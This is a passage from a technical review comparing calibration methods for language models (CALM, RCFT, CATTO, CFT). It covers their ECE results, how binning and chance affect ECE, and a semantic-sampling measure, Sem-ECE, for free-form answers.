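When the training questions came from the exams, CALM calibrated every model worse than temperature scaling did. Its conf-ECE was 0.175 for Llama and 0.253 for Mistral, compared with 0.022 and 0.056 for temperature scaling. Training CALM took about two hours on one GPU, while fitting a temperature took less than a minute. CALM did raise accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points, which temperature scaling cannot do.

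### RCFT against CATTO

Parikh and colleagues applied RCFT to Qwen 3 4B after DPO and compared it with CATTO, which adds a confidence term to DPO itself. When the training and test questions came from the same task, RCFT lowered DPO's ECE by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points, whereas in the 2025 paper it had roughly halved the errors of Llama and Mistral. CATTO's ECE was 0.2 to 3.8 points lower than RCFT's. RCFT's results varied between runs by 3.3 to 7.0 points, if those figures are standard deviations, so none of the five differences is clear.

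In a second experiment, they trained on MMLU and tested on the other tasks. CATTO had the lowest ECE among the three methods on all five:

| Test | DPO | RCFT | CATTO | Accuracy with CATTO | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 30.2 | 16.8% | 25% |
| SNLI | 17.7 | 30.6 | 16.2 | 38.7% | 33% |
| ANLI | 23.3 | 22.9 | 16.0 | 37.0% | 33% |
| TL;DR | 35.1 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 29.6% | 50% |
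| CommonsenseQA | 23.1 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 39.9% | 20% |

Parikh and colleagues describe these results as robust, but the accuracies suggest that the models could barely do the tasks. On TL;DR, which offers two options, always picking the option the models did not choose would have been right about 70% of the time. DPO and RCFT had similar accuracies. A method can reduce the ECE of such models just by lowering their confidence, whether or not it would help a model that understands the question.

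They also report that RCFT takes 18 to 39 times as long to train as DPO (1,410 to 2,909 minutes, compared with 70 to 78). RCFT used five passes through its data and DPO used six. CATTO used two passes through only 500 pairs and took 76 to 135 minutes, so each of its passes took three to five times as long as one of DPO's. Retraining on exam answers can be much faster than RCFT was here. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, five passes of label smoothing took about ten minutes on one GPU, with models about twice the size.

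### How far ECE moves by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE above zero. Suppose a bin holds $n$ predictions, each with confidence $p$ and a true chance $p$ of being right. The measured accuracy will still miss $p$ by an average of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 25 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, the average gap between accuracy and confidence due to chance is 0.064. With 250, it is 0.020. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each and makes the total larger. Using too few can make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel.

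The formula gives a rough idea of what a perfectly calibrated model would score on each of these tests if its confidence were spread evenly over the possible range:

| Test | Questions | Bins | ECE by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, Xiao and colleagues | 2,000 | 10 | 0.02 |
| CommonsenseQA, Parikh and colleagues | 500 | 20 | 0.06 |
| RewardBench 2, Parikh and colleagues | 187 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Free-form answers, Jin and colleagues | 300 | 10 | 0.06 |

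CFT's conf-ECE of 0.024 on Llama in 2025 was thus about as low as the test could measure. Chance error is much smaller for a model that is nearly always certain, because most of its predictions fall in one bin. Chance error also matters less when a model is overconfident in every bin, because it then raises some gaps and lowers others. Chance cannot explain CFT's error of 0.241 the next year.

Xiao and colleagues cite theory that the error in a binned ECE shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions. When they repeated the measurement with 14 bins, they based that number on a sample of 3,000, the size of the training set, but the 2,000 test questions would give 12 or 13 bins. Switching from 10 bins to 14 raised CFT's conf-ECE on Llama from 0.024 to 0.044. Chance alone should have added less than 0.01, so errors may have cancelled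 out within the wider bins. Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, but none of the three papers reports either.

### Grouping free-form answers by meaning

Apart from Jin and colleagues' free-form test, all of these tests give the model a fixed set of answers to choose from. Both Xiao and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), by several of the researchers behind CFT, proposes a measure for them called Sem-ECE:

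1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Take the share of answers in the chosen group, usually the largest, as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether that answer is right, and compute the ECE over many questions as usual.

If 14 of 20 answers are "Washington", 4 are "George Washington" and 2 are "Adams", the confidence in Washington is 18/20, or 0.90. If the grouping step failed to match the two names, the confidence would be 0.70. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities are not available. The paper tests it on five of these models.

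Choosing the largest group of answers and measuring its share on the same attempts overstates confidence. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In 20 attempts, one will usually come out ahead by luck, so the larger group will average 59% of the answers instead of 50%. The paper therefore also studies a version that picks the answer from one set of attempts and measures its share in another. The two versions agree on easy questions, where the same answer wins every time, but the second has a smaller calibration error on hard ones. Both become unbiased as the number of attempts grows.

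The results also depend on the sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, all 20 answers would be identical and the confidence would always be 1.

### Calibration over meanings in pretrained models

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that pretrained models are well calibrated by a measure of this kind, although they learn only to predict the next token. It explains this by the link between calibration and log loss. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to answers that mean "Washington" on questions where that answer is right half the time. Moving 20 points of probability to the other answers, without changing the proportions within either group, would lower the average log loss by 0.09. If a model can easily learn such a correction, training on log loss should already have made it. The trained model should then be close to calibrated over meanings as well as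 tokens.

The argument gives no such assurance after DPO, which minimises a different loss, or after fine-tuning in which the model memorises its training answers.

The paper limits its claim to this sampling-based kind of confidence and notes that high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. If a model's most common answer is always right but makes up only 40% of its attempts, the model has perfect accuracy and a calibration error of 0.60.

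### From PopQA to TriviaQA

Jin and colleagues used Sem-ECE to test whether retraining helps with free-form answers. They trained each model on PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and works, and tested it on 300 questions from TriviaQA, with 20 answers per question. The better CFT column uses the best of three weights for the calibration term.

| Model | Uncorrected | CFT | CFT, best weight | CALM |
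|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.051 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Olmo | 0.072 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Mistral | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Mean | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.067 |

With a fixed weight, CFT did worse than no correction on all four models. Choosing the best weight helped, but CFT still beat no correction only on Vicuna. CALM had the lowest average ECE, though its results on Llama and Olmo were almost the same as with no correction. On a test of this size, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.06, so only the larger differences mean much.

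Label smoothing had worked fairly well on the exams, but here it failed completely. Vicuna's Sem-ECE was 1.0, which is possible only if the model repeated a single answer to each question and was always wrong. Jin and colleagues do not report a temperature baseline. For free-form answers, a sampling temperature would change the answers, so accuracy would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same.

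Before correction, Vicuna had the lowest calibration error of the four models on the multiple-choice exams, at 0.058, but the highest on TriviaQA's free-form questions. Mistral had by far the highest error on the exams, at 0.335, but only 0.074 on TriviaQA. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions may therefore not predict good calibration on free-form ones, though four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the tests also cover different subjects.

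These results also don't show whether training on answer letters improves free-form calibration, because the CFT models in this test trained on PopQA's written answers. To find out, researchers would have to train a model only on the answer letters of exam questions and compare its Sem-ECE before and after training, preferably on the same questions with the options removed.
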